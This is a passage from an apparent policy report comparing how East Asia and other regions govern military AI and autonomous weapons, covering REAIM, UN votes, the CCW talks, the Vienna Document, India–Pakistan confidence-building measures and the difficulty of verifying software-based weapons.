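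REAIM's main achievement may be the UN resolution that grew out of it. South Korea and the Netherlands took the subject to the General Assembly in autumn 2024, and far more states supported the resolution than had ever endorsed a REAIM text. This has given South Korea unusual influence over the global debate for a country that has published no detailed rule on human control.

### The American declaration

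The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague and published a revised version in November 2023. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their service lives, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The revised version dropped the first version's commitment to human control over nuclear decisions.

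Close to 60 states, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and North Korea had not. It is therefore mostly an understanding among American partners, although it is more precise than anything ASEAN has adopted.

The declaration's current standing is doubtful. The United States has not publicly withdrawn from it, but the endorsing states are not known to have held a general meeting since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Ariga describes a 2026 Pentagon strategy that aims to put the newest AI models into operational use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This schedule leaves very little time for the testing and legal review that the declaration promises. Japan and South Korea can still follow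 the declaration, but they can no longer count on the United States, which wrote it, to press others to do so.

### How East Asia votes at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on military AI are recommendations, so a government that votes for one takes on no legal duty. The votes are still useful because they make each government's choice public.

In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A follow-up resolution a year later mainly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, and the United States also voted against that one. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The draft had met determined resistance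 in the Assembly's disarmament committee, whose UN voting record shows separate votes on 14 paragraphs. Japan, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore were among the draft's co-sponsors.

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have had steady support. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The third passed in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026, the disarmament committee approved a fourth text, urging states to "advance to negotiations", by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, which had not opposed the 2023 or 2024 resolutions, voted against this one, as did Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel. China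 abstained, as it had in 2025.

States were much more divided over AI in nuclear command. In resolution 80/23 of December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it.

The United States, Britain and France voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), although they had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions. A vote against the resolution therefore does not mean that a state wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. The three may have objected partly to the preamble, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. States that rely on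 nuclear deterrence tend to resist such language. The resolution also covers communications and control systems, not only the final decision to launch.

Japan abstained too. *Japan Explanation of Vote (Cluster 1)* (2025), from the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, cites the need to balance AI's risks and opportunities. That argument makes some sense for early-warning software, which might reduce false alarms if it works well, but it would be strange if applied to a launch order. Japan also depends on American nuclear weapons for protection, which probably made it reluctant to vote for a text that the United States opposed.

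The votes below took place on 1 December 2025. "For or absent" means that the UN account doesn't list the state as opposing or abstaining. For the nuclear text, the account lists only the opponents.

| State | REAIM texts endorsed | Political Declaration | Military AI | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The Hague | No | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained |
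| Japan | The Hague, Seoul; A Coruña unconfirmed | Yes | Co-sponsor | For or absent | Abstained |
| South Korea | All three | Yes | Main sponsor, with the Netherlands | For or absent | Not against |
| North Korea | None | No | Against | Against | Against |
| ASEAN states | Singapore at The Hague and Seoul; others vary | Singapore | Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore co-sponsored; others for or absent | For or absent | None against |
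| United States | The Hague, Seoul | Yes (author) | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | None | No | Against | Against | Against |

On all three resolutions, the United States voted the same way as North Korea and differently from its allies Japan and South Korea. China has been more careful, abstaining where others vote no. Abstaining has no downside for China and lets it present itself as more open to regulation than the United States.

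### The Geneva talks

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that states can extend by adding protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, but states have added no new protocols since 2003. The convention has 128 parties, including China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Russia. North Korea and several ASEAN members have not joined.

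The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate what they cautiously called "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026 (United Nations, 2025).

The experts finished on 4 September 2026. The best account of their text is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Their definition of a lethal autonomous weapon resembles the provisional one in their 2025 draft. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the time. The definition therefore covers a drone that searches an area for any enemy radar, but not a missile fired at one chosen ship.

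The experts also listed measures for obeying the laws of war. Forces should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and be able to stop a weapon where feasible. But the experts did not agree on any specific ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

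The parties then met from 16 November for the Seventh Review Conference, which had to choose a new mandate. They had very different proposals in front of them:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year.
- Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year.
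- The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The majority then gave way during the last night, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, "protocol" had been changed to "an instrument". Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by 3:30 a.m.

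The experts now have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will meet ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, considers it a victory for Russia and the United States.

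Both have a point. The experts will draft a text for the first time, starting from a definition that was still provisional a year ago. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, and they could not overcome the objections of two states, which can object again in 2028. None of these accounts names China among the states that blocked the mandate. Because Russia refused even the word "negotiate", China did not have to say what mandate it would have accepted.

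### What China calls unacceptable

In its July 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Many supporters of a treaty want the same two levels, but the five features that China lists for an unacceptable weapon are an obstacle to agreement.

| Feature | China's meaning | Systems that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough of a payload to kill | Jamming drones; unarmed patrol boats |
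| Autonomy | No human intervenes during the entire task | Aegis or Patriot missile defence on automatic, with a crew supervising |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Any drone with a working abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions and targets | Drones that attack only radars, such as Taiwan's Chien Hsiang |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what people expected | Nearly every known weapon, because forces normally fix the software before issuing it |

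China probably means that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, because otherwise lethality alone would make every rifle unacceptable. On that reading, a weapon that nobody can stop would not count as unacceptable if it lacked one of the other four.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, attacks radars much as the Chien Hsiang does, and in its original form it has no operator after launch. It is lethal, works alone and cannot be called back, but it is not unacceptable by China's list because it attacks only radars and does not evolve. A simple contact mine is a more extreme case. It has four of the five features, including that it sinks civilian and military ships alike, but it is not unacceptable by the list because it does not evolve.

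China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. The Harpy does not meet this description either, because nobody can suspend it. Under China's definitions it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and China has not explained what rules would apply to weapons in between. A swarm of armed drones that lost its radio links over the Taiwan Strait would also fall between the two categories.

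Critics could reasonably conclude that China wants a ban that covers weapons nobody has but not the ones it is building. A more generous view is that the list was a first offer in a slow negotiation, and that other states should hold China to the rule on suspension. Taken literally, that rule is stricter than the experts' September text, which calls for a way to stop a weapon only where feasible. Diplomats could learn more about China's position from asking whether it would accept a requirement that drones break off an attack when they lose contact with their operators than from another statement in favour of human control.

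### A treaty or existing law?

The Philippines has supported a treaty more actively than any other ASEAN state. In 2022 it joined mostly Latin American and African countries in proposing a draft protocol with specific prohibitions. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which the ASEAN states belong, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument in a paper submitted to the November conference. Singapore is closer to the middle, since it belongs to the movement but has also endorsed the American declaration.

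Japan and South Korea have preferred to start from existing law. In 2023 they joined the United States, Australia, Britain and Canada in proposing draft articles that would bar states from using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Those laws already require forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. On this view, governments mainly need to spell out how those duties apply to autonomous weapons.

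South Korea's armed sentry robot on the border with North Korea illustrates the difference between existing law and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Existing law would allow South Korea to switch the robot to fire by itself, as long as it could reliably tell a North Korean soldier from a civilian or a defector trying to surrender. The ban would forbid that mode however accurate the robot became. South Korea is short of soldiers, so it has an obvious reason to prefer existing law.

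In a submission to the United Nations in May 2024, Japan said that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work with no human involvement. It called for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions because it wanted states with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 finds this reasonable, because a protocol that China, Russia and North Korea refused to join would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours.

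The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines shows that this objection is serious. Governments negotiated it outside the CCW after the CCW's consensus process had produced weaker rules. Japan and the Philippines joined, but China, both Koreas, Russia and the United States did not, and the Korean border is still heavily mined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way might well have the same gaps in East Asia.

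But insisting on consensus also has a drawback, as the last night in Geneva showed. If Japan supports only rules that Russia accepts, there may never be any. The ban on blinding lasers, which 111 states have joined, suggests that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even if not every state joins. But that was an easier case, because few armed forces badly wanted those lasers, whereas most want autonomous drones, including the forces of Southeast Asian governments that vote for a treaty. Those governments' support would mean more if they also told their neighbours which drones they were buying.

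### Can middle powers go ahead alone?

To get around the deadlock, Ariga proposes that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands stop waiting for a grand agreement and use their place in the AI supply chain. They would do this through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. The United States cannot build military AI without its partners' chips, factories and manufacturing equipment, so they have some influence over the terms.

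They could agree on common requirements for testing, record-keeping and incident reports, and make these a condition for joint projects or access to shared computing power. They could also set standards for data, because one partner's corrupted data could spoil a model that all of them use. They would then hold shared training and talks with AI companies. The plan is appealing because engineers would build safeguards into a system while designing it, and no state outside the partnership could veto them.

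One weakness is that the allies also depend on the United States. Ariga acknowledges that allies who buy American AI will rely on American updates, much as F-35 operators do, and may use systems that have not passed the safeguards they support in public. Japan and South Korea also need American protection, so neither seems likely to withhold chip equipment because the Pentagon skipped a test.

Ariga's own example is the AI company Anthropic, which refused in February 2026 to remove safeguards from its models for the Pentagon. The US government banned the company's products, but American forces still used its Claude model in strikes on Iran. If Anthropic could not control how the military used its own model, a Dutch or Korean equipment supplier further up the supply chain would probably have even less control.

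The other weakness, which matters more for East Asia, is that neither China nor North Korea is a partner in Pax Silica. Good common standards would be worth having because they would make allied weapons less likely to malfunction near a Chinese ship. But they would not affect how Chinese drones behaved, and Beijing might see the arrangement as another way to keep it from advanced chips.

### The five tests

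| Test | REAIM | Political Declaration | UN resolutions | Geneva talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rivals members? | China endorsed only the first text; North Korea none | Only the United States and partners | All except Taiwan can vote | China, the United States and Russia, but not North Korea or Taiwan |
| Is it binding? | No | No | No | Not yet; a protocol would bind those that joined |
| Is it precise? | Slightly | Fairly, on testing and oversight | Little | On the definition, but not on bans |
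| Does anyone check compliance? | No | No | No | No |
| Has it worked under strain? | Support fell by almost half in 2026 | Doubtful since 2025 | The United States changed sides | Two states weakened the 2026 mandate |

The strain in these cases came from politics, not a military crisis. Between 2024 and 2026 the United States went from leading the effort to voting against it, and no other government has been able to take its place. South Korea worked with the Netherlands to keep the subject on the UN's agenda but could not retain the support of the United States, its ally.

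## How do other regions manage military technology, and does it work better?

Other regions have produced many texts on military technology, but these range from one-off appeals for a treaty to a right to inspect a rival's tank regiment, so the number of texts is a poor measure of their strength. Two regions are worth studying closely under the five tests. Europe once had an unusually demanding system of military transparency, but most of it has collapsed. India and Pakistan have hardly any regional organisation to rely on, yet a few narrow agreements between them have lasted through repeated fighting. No region has a binding rule on military AI that covers its main rivals.

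### How the Vienna Document works

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including the United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine. Its main set of confidence-building measures is the Vienna Document, which governments first adopted in 1990. They last revised it in 2011, ending what the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* calls an 11-year deadlock over modernising it. The commitments are politically but not legally binding. They apply in Europe, including Russia west of the Urals, and in Central Asia.

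The Vienna Document sets out a yearly routine and some steps for when a government is worried:

1. Every December, governments exchange data on their forces, down to the location and main weapons of each brigade or regiment.
2. A government gives at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops. Large numbers of tanks or guns also trigger the duty.
3. If an exercise has 13,000 or more troops, the government invites observers from the other members.
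4. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year of areas where others suspect a large exercise. A team of up to four people can arrive 36 hours after asking and stay for 48 hours.
5. Each state also accepts visits to check the December data, at a rate of one a year for every 60 units it has declared, up to 15.
6. A government that notices unusual troop movements can demand an explanation. The other side has 48 hours to reply, and the first can then call a meeting.

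Suppose Russia plans an exercise with 10,000 troops near Latvia. It has to announce the exercise six weeks ahead, but it doesn't have to invite observers. If Latvia doubts the troop figure, it can send four officers to check, unless other governments have already used up the three inspections Russia must accept each year.

An outsider could easily tell whether a state had kept these rules, but the rules have large gaps. A government can skip the 42 days' notice by holding a snap exercise, which the troops themselves don't expect. It can also divide a big exercise into several small ones on paper. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, just under the threshold for inviting observers, while Western governments estimated several times as many.

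The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reports on a proposal to lower the thresholds to reflect modern warfare. Lower thresholds would have covered more exercises, but they would still have been based mostly on troop numbers. A few hundred people could launch thousands of drones without coming near 9,000 troops.

### How the European system came apart

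The Vienna Document was one of three main instruments, which European governments designed to support each other (von Arx, 2012, *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*). The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of November 1990 limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each and set similar ceilings for artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory at short notice and share the pictures.

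The CFE treaty was arms control in the full sense, with strict checks. *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a legal commentary on the treaty, describes an initial 120-day period of extra inspections, which let each party check the others' declarations against the weapons in their depots. The parties then had three years to meet the limits, and they destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Many of these would have rusted away anyway after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, but the inspections allowed the parties to verify the reductions.

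Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2007. NATO governments had refused to ratify an updated version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia objected to being held to limits drawn up for Cold War Europe. It left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their part in it. The United States had left Open Skies in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left a year later.

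The Vienna Document remains in place, but it failed its two hardest tests. In March 2014, as Russian forces were taking over Crimea, Ukraine invited military observers from other OSCE states under the document, and armed men turned them back at the edge of the peninsula. In January 2022, Latvia asked to inspect an area of western Russia where troops were gathering. Russia refused, citing the pandemic, although its military exercise there was evidently going ahead. On 10 February, the three Baltic states asked Belarus to account for the troops on its territory. The next day Ukraine put similar questions to Russia, which did not answer within the required 48 hours. Two weeks later, Russian forces attacked Kyiv from Belarus.

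Each Russian refusal did at least make an innocent explanation less likely, because a government with nothing to hide usually lets four officers inspect. But satellite pictures had already shown the build-up, and the document gave nobody the means to stop it. The OSCE could do little more, because it decides by consensus, as ASEAN does. When the mandate of its monitoring mission in Ukraine ran out in March 2022, Russia blocked an extension.

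Before the invasion, Western governments wanted to close the document's loopholes, while Russia refused to modernise it as long as NATO treated Russia as a threat to contain. Even so, the Russian think tank PIR Center (2022), in a pre-war study, valued the document as a working way for military professionals to stay in contact. In Asia, Chinese officials have similarly distrusted rules that make American patrols near China's coast more comfortable. In both regions, the states that most needed reassurance disagreed about whether the rules favoured one side.

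### NATO's principles and the EU's exemption

Europe's newer rules on AI have not replaced any of this. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits the allies to six principles for AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Governability is the most concrete, because it includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

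These principles appear to influence what allies do at home. Afina reports in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* that, during consultations before the 2024 REAIM summit, several NATO members said the strategy had shaped their national policies. Some wanted a NATO regulator that could enforce legal and ethical requirements and investigate independently. Nothing comparable exists among the United States, Japan and South Korea. But Russia is not a NATO member, so the principles do little for relations between NATO and Russia, just as an American–Japanese standard would do little for relations with China.

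The European Union has binding law, inspectors and a court, but its AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems built only for military purposes. If a company later sells a military system for civilian use, the Act covers that use. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants.

EU governments share a market, a parliament and in most cases an alliance, but they would not put their weapons under common AI rules, partly because defence is legally a national responsibility in the EU. They also disagree about the weapons. The European Parliament and Austria have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while France stresses what AI can do for its strategic autonomy. The EU's lack of binding rules on military AI suggests that mutual trust is not enough to produce them.

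Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless thinks the Act has lessons for military AI. Romansky divides confidence-building measures into two kinds. Capability-based measures deal with the weapons themselves, through data exchanges or inspections, and behaviour-based measures deal with conduct and contact, through hotlines or regular talks. Because software is hard to inspect, Romansky expects more from behaviour-based measures and argues that they can work without verification.

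The Act is supposed to help with both. Developers can see early from its risk classes which rules a product will face, which makes everyone's behaviour easier to predict. Years of negotiation among governments, companies and experts also built some trust. Romansky therefore recommends that global talks spend less time on definitions and more on ranking risks, bring in the companies that write the software, and create an oversight body based on sharing information.

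The advice on risks is useful, and Japan's guideline already sorts defence projects in a similar way. The claim about trust is weaker, because the EU's members negotiated the Act inside institutions they had spent decades building, and companies that break it face heavy fines. China and Japan could quickly copy the four risk classes, but each would still have to trust the other to classify its drones honestly.

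### India and Pakistan

The rivalry between India and Pakistan is much closer to those in East Asia. Both countries have nuclear weapons and claim Kashmir, and their missiles could reach each other's cities within minutes. Their regional organisation, the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, excludes bilateral and contentious issues from its meetings, and its leaders last held a summit in 2014. Instead, the two countries have a handful of bilateral agreements, each about a specific danger.

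In the oldest of these agreements, signed in December 1988, India and Pakistan each promise not to attack the other's nuclear installations. On 1 January every year, each gives the other a list of its installations with their coordinates. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992, even through the 1999 Kargil war and the military standoff of 2001–02. Nobody checks whether the lists are complete, but an omission mainly hurts the country that makes it, because the agreement doesn't protect unlisted sites. Each side therefore has a reason to be honest.

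Later agreements require notice of large exercises near the border and keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from it. Since 2005 each side has had to give the other at least three days' notice of a ballistic missile test. These limits are set in kilometres and days, which makes them more precise than anything China and the United States have agreed.

India and Pakistan's most useful channel in a crisis is a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, the senior officers who run each army's day-to-day operations. These officers or their staff have normally spoken every week. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days with missiles, aircraft and large numbers of drones. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night. Pakistan reported shooting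 down Israeli-made Harop attack drones.

On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani director general called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop all firing at five o'clock Indian time. Shooting continued for some hours, but the ceasefire then held. The hotline let two officers with authority over their forces agree on a time, which is hard to do through public statements or a foreign mediator. It probably did not create the wish to stop, since both sides had strong reasons to end the fighting before it got worse. President Trump attributed the ceasefire to American mediation, which India denies.

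The exchange of nuclear lists also continued. During the crisis India suspended the Indus river water-sharing treaty, which had survived every earlier war, and Pakistan threatened to suspend the agreement that underpins their relations. Yet the two governments exchanged their lists as usual on 1 January 2026. Keeping up the lists takes almost no effort and neither side would gain from dropping them, whereas suspending the water treaty gave India a way to pressure Pakistan.

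An accident in March 2022 shows the limits of these arrangements. India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. The notification agreement covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles, so it did not apply. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline to warn it. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate. A drone whose software failed would present the same problem, and the hotline would help only if the country at fault used it.

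No known agreement between India and Pakistan covers military AI, and they disagree about whether one is needed. Pakistan, which has the weaker conventional forces, was an early supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons. India was one of only four states to vote against the UN's 2023 resolution on them. In June 2025, five weeks after the ceasefire, Pakistan co-hosted a regional consultation on military AI for the next REAIM summit. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* records warnings at the consultation that AI could speed up conventional fighting until it turned nuclear. Experts in these talks said the recent South Asian crisis demonstrated the danger.

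### Declarations in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa

States in other regions have been much more willing to call for a ban. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for a binding treaty with prohibitions and rules on autonomous weapons. Romansky counts 33 states in the initiative. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued their own declaration that September. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which also had 15 members, issued a similar one in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

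These texts are clearer about their aim than anything from ASEAN, whose members could not agree even to recommend a binding code. But they call for an international treaty without limiting the signatories' own forces in the meantime. Romansky describes them as one-off calls for action. The Belén and CARICOM texts also encourage states to exchange good practices, a confidence-building measure, although these states have no obvious rival whose confidence they need to win.

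The African Union has no known text specifically on military AI. African ministers adopted a general continental AI strategy in June 2024, and Afina reports that several governments were waiting for it before finishing their national policies. African states generally wanted a united front and prioritised a regional instrument over an international one, reasoning that neighbours could agree on details that a global text would have to leave out.

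Governments in these regions can agree more easily because few of them are preparing to fight each other. Costa Rica has no army, so it can promise to give up autonomous weapons without cancelling any planned purchases. Even Brazil, which has a large arms industry, does not have to worry that such a promise would leave it weaker than Argentina. China, however, has to consider American submarines before making a similar promise, and Japan has to consider Chinese drones.

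These regions are not necessarily peaceful. Afina cites an estimate of more than 30 armed conflicts in Africa that involve rebel or other non-state groups. Governments fighting such groups are less keen on bans. Some Latin American states worried in 2024 that prohibitions would limit their ability to fight armed gangs that already use AI. Mali, which was using Turkish drones against insurgents, joined India in voting against the 2023 UN resolution while it was still formally a member of ECOWAS. States seem to hesitate to support bans whenever they want the weapon for use against an enemy, whether a neighbour or an insurgency.

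### What Asian governments asked for

South Korea, the Netherlands and partner governments held five regional consultations on military AI in 2024 and five more in 2025 to prepare for the REAIM summits. Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all ten, and UNIDIR facilitated the second series. The summaries of the consultations do not name the governments behind most remarks, but they allow a rare comparison of what officials in each region wanted to discuss.

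| Region | Main concerns | Preferred way forward |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Security at sea; misuse; humanitarian harm; strategic stability | Divided on bans |
| Africa | Armed groups obtaining AI; dependence on foreign technology | A common African position |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Organised crime; human rights | Regulation, with some doubts about bans |
| Europe and North America | Legal compliance; risk management; speed of innovation | Divided between binding and voluntary rules |
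| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Armed groups; escalation to nuclear war | Formal rules, possibly a code of conduct |

Maritime security was a central and contentious subject at the Asian meeting in Singapore in February 2024. Governments wanted AI to help them watch and defend their waters. Autonomy particularly interested them because radio links often fail far out at sea, though those failures also prevent operators from recalling a vessel. They insisted on testing imported systems in local conditions before accepting them, which is sensible when the software has not been trained or tested on local traffic such as Southeast Asian fishing fleets.

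Asian governments were split on prohibitions. Some wanted to ban uses with highly destructive effects but allow those meant only to "neutralize" an opponent. Others preferred to judge case by case, to avoid losing useful technology to a blanket ban. Participants at a May 2025 meeting in Seoul pointed to the ASEAN defence ministers' statement as progress. Experts from the region complained about a lack of funding and urgency, and about the absence of many Pacific islands.

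The 2025 meetings also included an exercise in which participants had two months to buy three AI systems for a country in a worsening conflict. For each system, they could choose three safeguards from a list of ten. The Asia-Pacific group was buying uncrewed vessels, while the others were buying uncrewed aircraft. Participants in every region gave few votes to regular audits by an independent third party, and many cited confidentiality. Europeans and North Americans were more open to these audits than people from the Middle East and its neighbours, who gave them almost no votes. The votes show only the participants' preferences, but they suggest that reluctance to let outsiders examine military software is not unique to Asia.

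### Is East Asia unusually weak?

| Test | Vienna Document | NATO's AI principles | India–Pakistan measures | Belén, CARICOM and ECOWAS texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rivals members? | Yes, including Russia and Ukraine | No, only allies | Yes | Mostly no rivals to include |
| Is it binding? | Politically | Politically | The main agreements are, but the hotline is a practice | No |
| Is it precise? | Yes, in troops, days and inspections | Moderately | Yes, in kilometres and days | On the goal, but not on members' own conduct |
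| Does anyone check compliance? | Other members' officers | Mainly the allies themselves | Only the two sides | No |
| Has it worked under strain? | No, in 2014 and 2022 | No known test | Lists and hotline survived 2025; no call after the 2022 accident | No known test |

East Asia is not far behind other regions in governing military AI specifically. NATO's principles are firmer than ASEAN's, but neither region has rules that bind its rivals, and the EU deliberately excluded military systems from its AI Act, the strongest AI law in the world. The Latin American and African declarations are bolder but require less of the governments that signed them.

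East Asia looks weak in ordinary military transparency. China and Japan do not send each other yearly lists of their brigades, and neither has a right to inspect the other's exercises. Senior operations officers in Beijing and Washington do not hold a weekly call. India and Pakistan have kept up some of these practices for decades, so they are possible even between enemies.

China has accepted military inspections elsewhere. In 1996 and 1997 it signed agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limited forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, required notice of exercises and allowed each side to inspect the other's compliance. These agreements suggest that the Chinese system can tolerate inspections by foreign officers. But Beijing and Moscow had already ended their long hostility and settled most of their border, while China and Japan remain at odds over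 the Senkakus.

Better relations also came first in South America. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Civilian governments replaced the generals in the 1980s, the presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The rivalry had ended by then, but the agency may well have kept suspicion from returning, because a later government that wanted a bomb would have had to deceive or expel its neighbour's inspectors.

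Europe fits the same pattern with one important exception. States agreed to deep cuts and intrusive inspections in 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and the arrangement decayed as relations with Russia worsened. But the first steps came while the two blocs were still enemies. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The 1986 Stockholm agreement lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and gave states the right to carry out inspections, including on Soviet soil.

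Peaceful relations therefore explain most of the difference in ambitious agreements, such as weapon limits and regular inspections. But India and Pakistan exchange lists every January, and Soviet generals announced their manoeuvres to NATO, despite hostile relations. East Asian governments could copy those measures without first settling their disputes over Taiwan or the Senkakus. A weekly call between Chinese and Japanese operations officers would be a good candidate, because it requires no inspection and each side would notice at once if the other stopped answering. An arrangement with Taiwan would be harder, since India and Pakistan recognise each other as states, while Beijing would probably see even a routine call from Taipei's defence ministry as a claim to statehood.

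## What could states declare, notify or inspect when the weapon depends on software?

An inspector who visits a tank regiment under Europe's Vienna Document can count the tanks and compare the total with the regiment's declaration. The same inspector could count China's or Japan's uncrewed boats, but would learn little about what they can do. An engineer can load software overnight that lets a remotely piloted boat choose its own targets, without changing its hull, cameras or engine.

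Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a verification problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. Instead, they could measure the neutrons coming from the warheads, which differed between the two missiles. American and Russian physicists would interpret a neutron count the same way. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find nothing comparable for AI.

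If a state let foreign inspectors read the code of a patrol boat, they might learn how it recognises a warship, and therefore how to disguise one. They might still learn little about how the boat would behave, because most of a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read like instructions. Researchers are trying to translate these numbers into concepts people understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The boat might also be running a different version of the software a week after the inspection.

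In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". The same software can run on civilian and military networks, and even among military drones it is very hard to tell from the outside which use AI.

Fujimoto and Benz want research on two substitutes for the neutron detector. Governments could agree which parts of a system inspectors may examine (weights, code, training data or activity logs) and find ways to protect the rest. They could also monitor computing power, which is measurable. Fujimoto and Benz hypothesise that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally. This seems doubtful for the weapons most likely to meet in the East China Sea, because software that steers a boat or recognises a ship can run on a small chip. Monitoring computing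 power might work better for the large models that advise commanders.

### The main proposals

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre identified a partial solution. Outsiders can't see a drone's code, but they can observe its behavior, so they can check whether it follows a rule about its conduct. Horowitz and Scharre described about a dozen possible measures, without recommending any in particular.

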